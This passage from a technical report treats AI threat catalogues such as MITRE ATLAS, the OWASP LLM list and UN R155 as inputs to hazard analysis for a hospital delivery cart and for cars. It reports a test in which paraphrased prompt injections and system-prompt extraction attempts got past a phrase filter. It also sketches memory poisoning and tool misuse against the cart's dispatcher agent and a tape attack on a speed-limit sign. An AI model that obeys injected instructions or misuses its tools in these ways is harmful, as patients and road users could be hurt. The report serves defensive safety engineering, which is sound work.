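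Maiorano then tested a wider set of 60 attacks and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, paraphrase each one five times. The phrase filter blocked 4 of 20 prompt injections in their original wording (20%) and 5 of 100 paraphrases (5%). For attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of 8 originals (25%) and none of 40 paraphrases. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 42%. Even so, the low rate for the original wording is more worrying than the drop after paraphrasing, because the filter had blocked all 6 prompt injections in the first set.

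Maiorano also concludes that usage limits resist paraphrasing. This is plausible, since a limit on requests doesn't depend on their wording. But the experiment can't confirm it, because once the requests came slowly enough, the limits blocked nothing before or after paraphrasing.

A fifth server ran a real model, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind all the defences. Its block rates were identical to those of the phrase filter alone. Maiorano accepts that this can't show how much the model's own safety training contributes, because nobody tested the model without the filter. The scoring also counted a block only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal phrase or the server returned an error code, so if Gemini had refused in different wording, the attack would have counted as successful.

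The first four servers are stubs that return simple programmed replies and contain no language model, so all ten runs on each server gave identical counts and the repetition adds little evidence. The test for excessive agency only checked whether outsiders could see the list of tools. Requiring a login to see that list wouldn't stop the cart's dispatcher from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they were still attacks.

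The numbers are therefore weak evidence about real products, but the method is worth copying. The cart's team could send the same malicious messages to the dispatcher with only the message filter on, then with only the staff login, then with only the lock controller's check. The team should send them slowly and count how often a drawer opens.

### When a mitigation causes a hazard

Suppose the manufacturer adds a detector that stops the cart whenever an image looks adversarial. The detector examines five images per second, or 18,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, so the cart would have about 1.8 false alarms per hour of driving. If each causes a separate stop, and a porter needs five minutes to check and restart the cart, ten hours of driving would include 18 stops and an hour and a half of delay, which would make H3, late medicine, a daily event.

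The manufacturer could make the cart wait for three suspicious images in a row before stopping. This would remove many false alarms but delay a genuine stop by up to 0.6 seconds, making H1 more likely. It might be better for the cart to slow down and rely on the distance sensor. If alarms stop the cart instead, staff may switch the detector off, and a prankster could halt deliveries with a pattern designed to trigger it.

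Other mitigations can create hazards too:

| Mitigation | Security benefit | Possible new hazard on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model in the cloud | Attackers have less access to the model | Detections arrive late over a weak wireless connection (H1) |
| Adversarial training | Printed patterns work less often | The model misses more people in ordinary clothes (H1) |
| Human approval of every unlock | Fewer malicious commands succeed | An urgent medicine waits for a busy nurse (H3) |
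| Limits on an agent's tool calls | Runaway loops stop early | The dispatcher reaches its limit in the middle of a delivery (H3) |

The second row could easily make the cart more dangerous overall. If the cart passes 500 people a day, and adversarial training raises the share of ordinary people that the model misses from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the model will miss one more person every two days on average. The training would protect against an attack that may never happen. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that optimising for robustness can make a model less fair, so the extra misses might fall mostly on groups that the training images already represent poorly.

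MITRE acknowledges that human approval has drawbacks and recommends basing the need for approval on the consequences of each action. For example, the cart might need a nurse's approval to unlock strong painkillers but not vitamins. The team should analyse each new mitigation as it would any other design change. In STPA, for example, the team would add "stop the cart" to its list of control actions.

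### The case for starting with the catalogue

Despite these problems, the catalogue's mitigations make a good first list. They take minutes to read and include measures that mechanical engineers might not think of, such as keeping a history of every change to a dataset. In the small air traffic experiment described earlier, security experts with a catalogue also got better marks for their controls. ATLAS links mitigations to techniques, so an analyst who has already matched attacks to the cart can find the related defences quickly.

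Some hazards also lack a strong barrier. If the dispatcher stores the wrong bed number for a patient, the right nurse may open the right drawer with a valid badge and take the medicine to the wrong bed. No lock or bumper would prevent this. In its Memory Hardening mitigation, MITRE advises developers to record the source of each change to an agent's memory and keep earlier versions. This would at least help staff find and undo the error.

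For each mitigation linked to an attack that applies to the cart, the team can write a testable requirement, name the barrier that the mitigation supports, or record why it rejects the mitigation. Measures that support a barrier deserve as much care as the barrier itself. Primatech reports that the Center for Chemical Process Safety includes protection against unauthorised changes and cyberattacks among its seven core attributes of an independent protection layer. The cart's distance sensor would lack that attribute if anyone on the hospital network could replace its software. To remedy this, the team could adopt code signing directly from ATLAS.

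## How are the catalogues used in automotive threat analysis?

Car makers have less choice than the hospital cart's manufacturer in how they analyse attacks, because in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea they need official approval for each type of vehicle. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) explain in *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* that UN Regulation No. 155 has made cybersecurity part of that approval. Car makers can do the required risk assessment using the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) procedure in the standard ISO/SAE 21434.

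### The steps of a TARA

The standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide for system architects, divides a TARA into seven activities. Catalogues help with some of these activities but add little to others.

| Activity | What the analyst does | What a catalogue can add |
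|---|---|---|
| Asset identification | Lists what needs protection, and the damage scenarios (harm to road users) that could follow from an attack on it | A reminder of a missing asset, such as training data |
| Threat scenario identification | Describes how someone could compromise a security property of an asset, such as its integrity | Descriptions of attacks |
| Impact rating | Rates each damage scenario from negligible to severe for safety, financial, operational and privacy effects | Almost nothing |
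| Attack path analysis | Works out the steps by which an attacker could carry out the threat scenario | Techniques, including those that only prepare an attack |
| Attack feasibility rating | Rates each path from very low to high | Evidence of what an attacker needs |
| Risk value determination | Combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5 | Nothing |
| Risk treatment decision | Decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Mitigations that engineers can turn into requirements |

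A damage scenario is close to what safety engineers call a loss. None of the seven activities includes identifying the hazard that comes between the attack and the injury, so the analyst has to add that step.

An attacker can often carry out one threat scenario through several attack paths. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that the standard's example uses the highest feasibility rating among the paths. This prevents one kind of double counting. An analyst who enters five ATLAS techniques as paths to the same threat scenario gets the same risk value as for the easiest path alone, whereas entering them as five threat scenarios adds five risks to the TARA.

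### The UN's own threat catalogue

Annex 5 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats, attack methods and mitigations. It is a threat catalogue like ATLAS, but it has legal force. A car maker must consider the risks from every threat in Part A of the annex, and the approval authority must refuse approval if the car maker hasn't. The car maker must also apply the annex's mitigations where they are relevant, or use a different one if the listed mitigation isn't good enough.

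Part A has 67 numbered examples under 30 broader threats. They cover back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and weaknesses left by designers. A few can happen without an attacker, such as when an administrator shares data by mistake.

None of the 67 mentions AI, a machine-learning model or training data, but some are broad enough to cover attacks on models anyway.

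| Attack | Nearest entry in Annex 5 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | 32.1: manipulation of the information that a sensor collects | The words fit, but the heading concerns physical manipulation of systems, and the example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor |
| Poisoned training data | 12.3: manipulation of software before an update | Fits if the poisoned model reaches the car in an update, although the entry doesn't mention data |
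| Tainted model from a supplier | 27.1: software engineered to enable an attack | Fits well |
| Model extraction | 19.1: extraction of proprietary software | Fits someone who copies the model file, but not someone who rebuilds the model from its answers |
| Prompt injection into a voice assistant | 6.1: accepting information from an untrusted source | Fits loosely, because the entry is about communication channels |

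The mitigations are a worse fit. For information from untrusted sources, the annex requires the vehicle to verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, but a road sign has no digital signature to check. For manipulated updates, it requires secure update procedures, but these would still deliver an already poisoned model to every car. UNECE's suggestion for falsified driving data, to compare data from different sources, is more useful. For example, a car could check a speed-limit sign against a digital map.

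The annex also cites OWASP for examples of security controls, but doesn't name a particular list. These references concern access to data, code and servers, so they don't make OWASP's AI lists part of the regulation.

The regulation requires a car maker to consider "any other relevant risk" as well as those in Annex 5. For machine learning, going through ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy would be a reasonable way to do this. Authorities may not notice if a car maker doesn't, since an official can check Annex 5's 67 numbered examples much more easily than compliance with an open-ended duty. The authority also tests a sample of the vehicle's security measures, focusing on risks that the TARA rates as high, so it is less likely to test for an attack on the camera model if the TARA omits it.

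### Studies of AI attacks on vehicles

*Cybersecurity challenges in the uptake of artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* (Dede, Hamon et al., 2021), a report for ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the tasks AI performs in automated vehicles and the policies that apply. It came out in February 2021, about six months before the final version of ISO/SAE 21434. ENISA said at the time that replacing human drivers should reduce accidents but might create a completely different type of risk.

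Published TARAs that start from ATLAS still seem to be rare. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* comes close, using MITRE's CAPEC catalogue and STRIDE in a TARA for autonomous vehicles. CAPEC covers software attacks in general, so the study shows that a catalogue can fit into a TARA, but not how well an AI catalogue would work.

Wooderson and colleagues match AI attacks to vehicle functions. They extend the threat classes of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Linux Foundation project, and produce this list:

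| Vehicle function | Possible attacks |
|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition | Evasion |
| Object detection | Evasion, poisoning |
| Battery health prediction | Poisoning, model extraction |
| Voice assistant and other generative AI | Inference of personal information |

An analyst could use the list to screen catalogue entries at the start of a TARA, but shouldn't rule out attacks because the list omits them. For example, the list gives only evasion for sign recognition, but poisoned training images could also make a model misread signs.

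Other researchers have also tried to supply the ratings. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, rates 35 published attack papers for impact and feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 and offers an online tool for rating new ones. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) presents DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models instead of a fixed threat library. It found 11 critical attack paths in four projects. DefenseWeaver rates impact from a general understanding of the threat and of how people use the system, because its designers consider impact "not product-specific".

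That assumption is doubtful for safety. Misreading a speed limit sign may do no harm if the car only displays the limit on its dashboard, but it could kill someone if the car sets its own speed from the sign.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from five weaknesses in the models instead of a list of attacks. The weaknesses are poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each one, they carry out a TARA alongside a HARA (hazard analysis and risk assessment), the safety procedure in ISO 26262. This approach can find threats that a catalogue user might miss. For example, when considering inefficiency, they identified an attacker who uses flickering lights to slow down the car's perception, whereas an analyst reading ATLAS's entry on denial of service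 might think only of floods of requests.

A catalogue could have improved their asset list, though. They identified six assets but set aside three, including the training pipeline, as not directly affected by the five weaknesses. Yet they list poisoned training images as a threat, under the behaviour of the model. Any of the main catalogues would have given them a reason to keep the pipeline, where a defender could check the images.

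Their HARA also lists "misclassification from crafted adversarial inputs" as a hazard. This entry describes an attack, but a hazard should be an unsafe state of the vehicle. Their TARA lists similar attacks, so a car maker that copied both tables could count the same possible crash twice.

### An altered speed-limit sign

Suppose a car's cruise control sets its speed from the signs that a camera model reads. Near a school, someone puts tape on a 30 km/h sign so that the model reads 80, although most people would still read 30. The TARA might look like this:

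| Part of the TARA | Content |
|---|---|
| Asset | The speed limit that the camera model reports to the cruise control |
| Security property | Integrity: the reported limit is the real one |
| Damage scenario | The car speeds up near the school and hits a child |
| Threat scenario | Someone alters a sign so that the model reports a higher limit |
| Impact | Safety: severe |
| Attack path | Try out tape designs on a public model; put the tape on the sign; wait for a car |
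| Feasibility | Medium |
| Risk value | 4 |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk by checking signs against a map |
| Catalogue entries | Physical Countermeasures (ATLAS); 32.1 (Annex 5) |

The feasibility rating has to be based on a test of this car, because most published sign attacks failed on the commercial vehicles described earlier. The risk value comes from the example matrix in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, where the most serious impact has a risk value of 5 if feasibility is high and 3 if it is low.

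To justify the damage scenario, the analyst has to work out the car's speed. If the car reaches the sign at 50 km/h and accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, it will be travelling at about 70 km/h at a crossing 60 metres further on, with more than five times the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h.

The analyst shouldn't estimate the safety impact from scratch, because the car's HARA should already contain the hazard "the car drives too fast for the road". In a HARA, engineers rate three things:

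- **Severity:** how badly people could be hurt.
- **Exposure:** how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters.
- **Controllability:** how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm.

Together these give an ASIL (automotive safety integrity level), which determines how rigorous development must be. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, the criteria for TARA's impact rating derive from ISO 26262. The analyst can therefore copy the severity from the HARA and record the hazard's identifier beside it.

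Exposure ratings shouldn't be copied from the safety analysis. A car may spend only 1% of its driving time near schools, which makes a random fault there less likely, but an attacker can choose the school and put up the tape just before the children go home.

Controllability only partly carries over. An attentive driver might notice the car accelerating and then brake, but Pavlitska and colleagues give adversarial inputs the worst controllability rating because highly automated cars don't have a driver to fall back on. If the car maker retains some of the risk because it assumes drivers will be attentive, the standard requires it to record the reason as a cybersecurity claim. The car maker can then monitor whether the assumption holds.

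### The attacker never touches the car

The tape is on a sign that belongs to the road authority, so the sign won't appear in a list of the car's assets. An analyst might list the camera image instead and conclude that its integrity is intact, because the image accurately shows a sign with tape on it. Listing the reported speed limit as the asset avoids this problem, because that number is wrong even though the image is accurate.

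Pavlitska and colleagues' tables show how easily this can become confusing. They assign a crafted object in the scene to the integrity of the sensor data, but a sticker on another vehicle to the outputs of perception, although the camera records what is really there in both cases. They also give "physical access" as a reason for rating the crafted object's feasibility as medium, although for the speed-limit sign this means access to a pavement, which anybody has.

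The car maker can't guard every road sign, so its controls have to be in the car. One option is to use the lower limit whenever the sign and the map disagree. This would stop the attack with tape near the school, and the car would still obey a temporary sign at roadworks. But it would help an attacker who made a motorway sign look like a 30, because the car would slow down in fast traffic and another vehicle might hit it from behind. The requirement should therefore also limit how sharply the car brakes in response to a sign alone.

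The attack may also leave little evidence. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attacks, but a log that contains only "limit: 80" wouldn't show whether the cause was tape, dirt or a model error. The car would also need to save the image.

One altered sign can fool every car of the same type that passes it, but this also makes the attack easier to discover. If 200 cars report a limit of 80 where the map shows 30, the car maker can investigate the sign and warn other cars. The regulation already requires continual monitoring of vehicles on the road, though not specifically for mismatches between detected speed limits and maps.

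### Mud on the same sign

Now suppose a passing lorry has splashed mud on the sign, and nobody has tampered with it. The mud closes the gaps in the 3, the model reads 80, and the car speeds up. This case falls under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design when no part has failed.

UL, a safety certification company, illustrates the reasoning with an animal that is missing from a model's training data. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition. It reveals a weakness in the specification and could lead to a collision. Similarly, the mud is a triggering condition that reveals the model's tendency to confuse a partly covered 3 with an 8.

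| Cause of the wrong speed limit | Standard | Where the details belong |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes the number | ISO 26262 | The functional safety analysis |
| Mud covers part of the sign | ISO 21448 | The analysis of triggering conditions |
| Someone puts tape on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 | The TARA |

It isn't always clear which standard applies. A teenager who puts a band's sticker on the sign alters it deliberately but isn't trying to mislead a car. The team could reasonably treat the sticker as it would treat mud, and the hazard would be the same in either case.

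The vehicle's hazard log should list the hazard once, with one severity rating and all three causes beneath it. Mud and tape remain separate causes under the merging rule, because tests on dirty signs provide little evidence of how often someone will attack. The model's confusion of the two digits needs only one record, linked to both causes.

The tape also has to be in the TARA, because the approval authority examines the car maker's risk assessment for threats. Its threat scenario can refer to the hazard by its identifier. The two teams should share their results. If ordinary mud often causes the model to make mistakes, an attacker may need very little skill. When a red team finds a tape design that works, the safety team can look for dirt or damage with a similar effect.

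### ISO/PAS 8800 and attacks on AI

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to vehicle-level standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and the non-AI parts. A hazard such as "the car drives too fast for the road" therefore stays in the vehicle's hazard log, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once engineers assign a safety requirement to the camera model.

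Attacks are not a main subject of ISO/PAS 8800. None of its clauses has a heading on cybersecurity, and its table of related publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* claims that the standard emphasises strong cybersecurity measures, but the standard's introduction and list of contents don't support this.

It does address attacks indirectly, through robustness. Pavlitska and colleagues list robustness among the model properties it covers, and robustness testing and redundancy among the measures it recommends. Requiring the model to tolerate partly covered digits would help against both mud and tape. But tape that an attacker has designed to fool the model is a much harder test than random dirt, so the security team needs to supply examples of such tape.

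A TARA isn't among the sources of AI safety requirements that *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists from ISO/PAS 8800. They are:

- functional requirements
- safety requirements assigned to the AI system
- the definition of its input space, meaning the inputs it has to handle
- AI safety properties
- safety analyses of the AI system
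- weaknesses found during operation

A practical way to use the results of a TARA is to include them in the definition of the input space. For example, engineers could define it to include speed-limit signs with up to 15% of each digit covered, whatever covers it. The 15% is an invented figure, and a real one should be based on both the red team's tape designs and photographs of dirty signs.

### Revisions under way

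The EU's January 2025 text of UN Regulation No. 155 includes three supplements. The second improved the explanations and examples for spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In April 2026, the UK proposed changing the Annex 5 threat table to cover "operator risks", as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports. A formal proposal on how the regulation applies to converted vehicles followed in July. GlobalAutoRegs doesn't mention machine learning in its summary of either proposal.

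A change could also come from outside the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UNECE working party on automated vehicles had AI and draft rules for automated driving systems on its May 2026 agenda. Wooderson and colleagues describe two general AI security standards, ISO/IEC 27090 and one from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, that were at an early stage in August 2025.

ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which was still a draft in December 2025, will supplement ISO/SAE 21434. It develops the cybersecurity assurance levels outlined in an annex to that standard. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) explains that car makers can use these levels to justify how much work they put into each part. The level depends on the impact of an attack and on the attack vector, which usually means how the attacker reaches the product, for instance over a network or by handling it. Someone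 who alters a sign with tape doesn't reach the product in either way, so a car maker may have trouble assigning a level to the altered sign.

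## How does a hazard log stay traceable when a catalogue changes?

The cart's hazard log cites catalogue entries so that an engineer can look up an attack's details years later. This works only if the citation still leads to the text the analyst read. MITRE, OWASP and NIST have all changed their catalogues in ways that can break a citation or, worse, redirect it to a different risk.

### How the catalogues have changed

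When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalogue had 30 techniques. By October, it had more case studies but still 30 techniques. The total reached 66 in September 2025, and an independent copy of MITRE's data file, *MITRE ATLAS*, gives 101 for 27 May 2026. *MITRE ATLAS* lists updates in 18 months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months, but releases are now monthly.

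Names and version numbers change too. In September 2025, MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The May 2026 file is version 2026.05, while earlier versions had numbers such as 5.4.0. A spreadsheet that sorts these as text puts 2026.05 before 5.4.0, so the newest version looks like the oldest.

OWASP numbers the risks on its LLM list by rank, so a code can pass to a different risk in each edition. LLM06 has had three meanings:

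| Edition | Meaning of LLM06 | Effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Helps an attacker prepare |
| 2025 | Excessive Agency | The wrong drawer opens (H2) |
| 2026 | Unbounded Consumption | Medicine arrives late (H3) |

The first meaning comes from the slides of OWASP (2023). The third comes from the new order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, and OWASP confirms that Excessive Agency now ranks third. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight. Only LLM01 and LLM02 therefore keep their 2025 meanings.

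Pages that use an identifier's old meaning also remain online. On the same OWASP site, one page uses LLM06 for Sensitive Information Disclosure and another uses LLM06:2025 for Excessive Agency, so someone who searches for "LLM06" without the year could find either.

NIST has renumbered its taxonomy series twice. It published a draft as IR 8269 (NIST, 2019), then replaced it in March 2023 with a draft of AI 100-2. The final version is labelled E2023 but came out in January 2024. The current draft by Vassilev and colleagues is SP 2400-102.

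Even a full NIST identifier doesn't always identify a single file. On 1 April 2025, NIST replaced the PDF of Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 edition with a corrected one under the same identifier. The corrections covered author affiliations and the figure descriptions used by screen readers. They shouldn't affect a hazard log, but a later correction might.

ATT&CK, which the cart's team needs for ordinary cyberattacks, has changed in other ways. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. In October, it restored a retired technique for attacking mobile phones, Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared nine major versions earlier. If nurses called the cart from a phone app and the team had deleted its row for this technique, the team would have had to write the row again.

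### What to record with each link

Each link from the log to a catalogue should have five fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
| Edition | 2025 |
| Identifier | LLM06 |
| Name | Excessive Agency |
| Date on which the analyst read it | 14 March 2026 |

The fields overlap on purpose. If someone leaves out the edition, the name still shows which LLM06 the analyst meant. If MITRE renames a technique, readers may still be able to find it by its identifier. If a publisher corrects a file without changing its label, the date helps show which version the analyst used.

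The analyst should also save a copy of the entry's text so the team can compare it with later versions. MITRE's *Version History* links to past versions of the ATT&CK website, but the team shouldn't depend on every publisher to keep an archive.

Exclusions need the same five fields, and so do notes that an analyst found no entry for a failure. A failure with no entry in ATLAS 5.0.0 may have one in a version with 35 more techniques.

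### Six kinds of change

When a new edition comes out, the analyst looks up each cited entry by its identifier and checks that the name and description still match. If they don't, the analyst searches for the old name, and then for the effect of the attack. An analyst who matched entries by identifier alone would wrongly conclude, for example, that Excessive Agency had become Unbounded Consumption between OWASP's 2025 and 2026 editions.

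The analyst then puts each change into one of six classes, each with its own rule for review:

| Class | Meaning | Review rule |
|---|---|---|
| Added | The entry is new, or the publisher has restored it | Screen it as in the forward pass, and recheck failures marked "no entry found" |
| Renamed | The meaning is the same, but the name or code is new | Update the link and keep the old name beside it |
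| Split | Several entries now share the old meaning | Link each cause to the right entry, and check that the controls cover every part |
| Merged | One entry now covers several old ones | Update the links, but keep causes separate if they need different controls |
| Retired | The publisher has withdrawn the entry | Keep the cause and its controls, and record the last edition that had the entry |
| Redefined | The entry now covers more, less or something else | Repeat the forward pass for this entry, and recheck any exclusion based on it |

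When a change fits two classes, the team should follow the more demanding rule. For example, it should treat the change from Overreliance to Misinformation as a redefinition, not just a new name.

The retirement of an entry is the easiest catalogue change to mishandle. A publisher might withdraw an entry because it overlaps with another or no longer fits the list, and neither reason makes the attack harder to carry out.

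### Five rows from the cart's log

The table compares five old links with current editions. It leaves out identifiers and dates to save space.

| Cause in the log | Old entry | Current entry | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets the dispatcher to misuse its drawer tool (H2) | LLM Plugin Compromise (ATLAS, before 5.0.0) | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Renamed, or possibly redefined |
| The dispatcher reveals which drawers open without approval (enables H2) | System Prompt Leakage (OWASP, 2025) | Hidden Context Exposure | Redefined |
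| An intruder hides in the cart's computer or turns off its software checks (enables H1) | Defense Evasion (ATT&CK, before version 19) | Stealth; Defense Impairment | Split |
| Someone forges an unlock command or a drawer's status report (H2) | Unauthorized Command Message; Spoof Reporting Message (ATT&CK, before version 19) | Unauthorized Message, with a sub-technique for each | Merged under one parent |
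| Someone copies the dispatcher's model to practise prompt injection (enables H2) | Model Theft (OWASP, 2023) | None with that name | Retired |

**The drawer tool.** MITRE's release note lists the old and new names but not whether the meaning changed. It may have changed, because "compromise" sounds like an attack that damages a tool, while "invocation" sounds like an agent using an undamaged tool for the attacker's benefit. The analyst has to compare the descriptions to find out. If the log's only control is a check for tampering with the drawer tool, it wouldn't help when the dispatcher misuses a tool that works perfectly.

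Real Python explains that the renamed OWASP entry covers any context that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back. On the cart, that could include the patient list as well as the dispatcher's instructions. A visitor who read the list could learn which drawer holds strong painkillers. The team should therefore add the patient list to the hazard log's row for this leak and consider giving the dispatcher only the details of the current delivery.

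**The intruder.** Before the split, "monitor the hospital network" might have looked like an adequate control for the whole row. The two parts now need separate treatment, because hiding gives an intruder more time, but turning off the check on the distance sensor's software weakens a barrier against H1. For that part, the team could require the cart to stay still unless the check is running. Hermes Codex's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 analysis*, an unofficial guide, reports that the technique Impair Defenses moved from T1562 to T1685, so the row's identifiers need attention too.

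Both forged-message attacks now have the same parent technique, so they could look like duplicates in a log sorted by parent. They should remain separate causes because they need different controls. The drawer lock could reject a forged command that lacks a valid digital signature, while a second sensor on the drawer could expose a false report that the drawer is closed.

Real Python reports that OWASP dropped Model Theft from the 2025 edition of its list. Attackers can still copy a model, so the team can keep the row in its hazard log and link it to Extract AI Model in ATLAS.

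Comparing existing rows doesn't reveal new entries, so the analyst has to read them separately. The September 2025 release of ATLAS added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, including one for poisoning an agent's memory. That entry could have led the team to consider the visitor who creates a false standing arrangement for bed 4, even though no earlier row mentioned the dispatcher's memory.

### What software can do with a changelog

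With each major ATT&CK release, MITRE provides a changelog that software can read. It separates three ways in which an entry can leave the catalogue:

- **Revoked:** another entry replaces it.
- **Deprecated:** the entry is no longer in use, and nothing replaces it.
- **Deleted:** the entry is no longer in the data at all.

MITRE's *Relationship Types* describes a "revoked-by" link from an old entry to its replacement. A short program could follow these links and update the log's identifiers. The April 2026 release revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems and named a replacement for each, so the program could have updated the two forged-message links without human help.

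ATLAS may become similarly easy to track. MITRE's ATLAS team has public code repositories that include the catalogue in STIX, a standard format for threat information, and a copy of ATT&CK Sync, a tool that helps organisations adopt new ATT&CK versions. NIST publishes its taxonomy as a PDF and OWASP publishes its LLM list as a document, so analysts will probably have to do more of the work of comparing versions by hand.

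The markers need checking, though. According to MITRE's *Archived changelog*, in October 2020 MITRE deprecated everything in PRE-ATT&CK, a separate section on how attackers prepare. MITRE had moved this material into two new tactics and told readers where to find the replacements. A program that assumed deprecated entries had no replacements would have missed them.

Version numbers are also a weak guide to whether an entry's meaning has changed. In MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v14.0 and v14.1*, the entry for the Astaroth malware goes from version 2.1 to 2.2, but the only other changes listed are a date and the version of the data format. STIX Project's *Versioning in STIX*, an older guide, suggests a major update whenever the meaning changes, as when "phishing" becomes "spear phishing". This rule is sensible, but somebody still has to judge whether the meaning has changed.

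A program that flags every difference between catalogue versions would produce too many alerts. When MITRE added maturity grades to the ATLAS data file, a comparison of whole records would have flagged every technique with a new grade. The team should compare names, descriptions and mitigations first, and check maturity grades separately. MITRE's *ATT&CK Changes Between v15.1 and v16.0* makes descriptions easier to compare by colouring added, changed and deleted words.

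Comparing the old and new wording of a catalogue entry, however carefully, can't determine whether a hazard has changed. An analyst also has to know how the cart works. If MITRE added "or projected light" to an entry about adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts, those three words would matter a great deal for the cart's safety. Someone wearing a patterned coat hides only themselves from the cart, but someone with a projector could hide a patient who doesn't know anything is wrong. But rewriting the whole entry in plainer English might not change the hazard.

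### Fixed edition or continuous updating?

A team could keep one edition of each catalogue until the next scheduled safety review, or it could update the log with every release.

A fixed edition gives engineers, testers and auditors the same text to work from. It also avoids repeated approvals, which can take far longer than the edits. New entries may need correction, so a team that waits can avoid some of these revisions. Even MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has to update its mappings between ATT&CK and security controls as new ATT&CK versions come out twice a year.

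The main drawback is delay. With a yearly review, an entry published just after one review would wait almost twelve months for the next.

Screening each release for new techniques would take little time. ATLAS grew by 35 techniques in the eight months to May 2026, or between four and five a month. At 20 minutes each, screening them would take about an hour and a half a month. A yearly review would cover about 52 techniques and take more than 17 hours. Sub-techniques and reworded entries would add to both figures.

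For the cart, it is probably better for an analyst to read every release and classify the changes within a few days, while the argument in the approved safety case keeps citing a fixed edition. Changes that don't affect the argument wait in a list until the next review. The analyst can also look for possible causes in draft editions, such as NIST's SP 2400-102.

This arrangement fails if nobody is in charge of the list, so the log should name the analyst responsible for each catalogue and give the date of the last release they checked.

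### Changes that can't wait for the next review

The class of a change doesn't determine how urgent it is. A new entry may be irrelevant to the cart, while a small rewording may undermine a barrier. The team should reopen the safety argument at once if a change does any of the following:

- **It shows a way past a barrier.** The team assumed that an attacker would have to reach the cart to cover its distance sensor. An entry about blinding such sensors from across a room would make that assumption false.
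- **It shows that two barriers can fail together.** For example, one attack might disable both the distance sensor and the bumper switch through the same maintenance software.
- **It contradicts the reason for an exclusion.** The team might have excluded an attack because nobody outside the hospital could reach the message system.
- **It provides much stronger evidence for an attack that the team had accepted.** If the argument depends on an attack having worked only in a laboratory, a change in its maturity grade from "feasible" to "realized" removes that support.
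- **It reveals a hazard that isn't in the log.**

OWASP's 2026 edition provides a real test of the first condition. According to the security company Citadelo, OWASP now states that developers can't prevent prompt injection and should assume the model will be fooled when they design systems. A manufacturer would have to reopen its argument if it had counted a message filter as its barrier against H2, but not if it had relied on the drawers' badge reader.

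New names, new codes and retired entries don't by themselves justify reopening the argument. The exception is a retirement that comes with new evidence, for instance if the cart relied on a mitigation that MITRE withdrew because attackers had learned to defeat it.

The hospital can sometimes keep the carts in service while the argument is reopened. If an entry cast doubt on the distance sensor, the hospital could halve the speed limit while engineers tested the sensor. With the same brakes, the cart's braking distance would fall from 0.7 metres to about 0.18 metres. But deliveries would be slower, so the team would first have to check that urgent medicines could still arrive on time.
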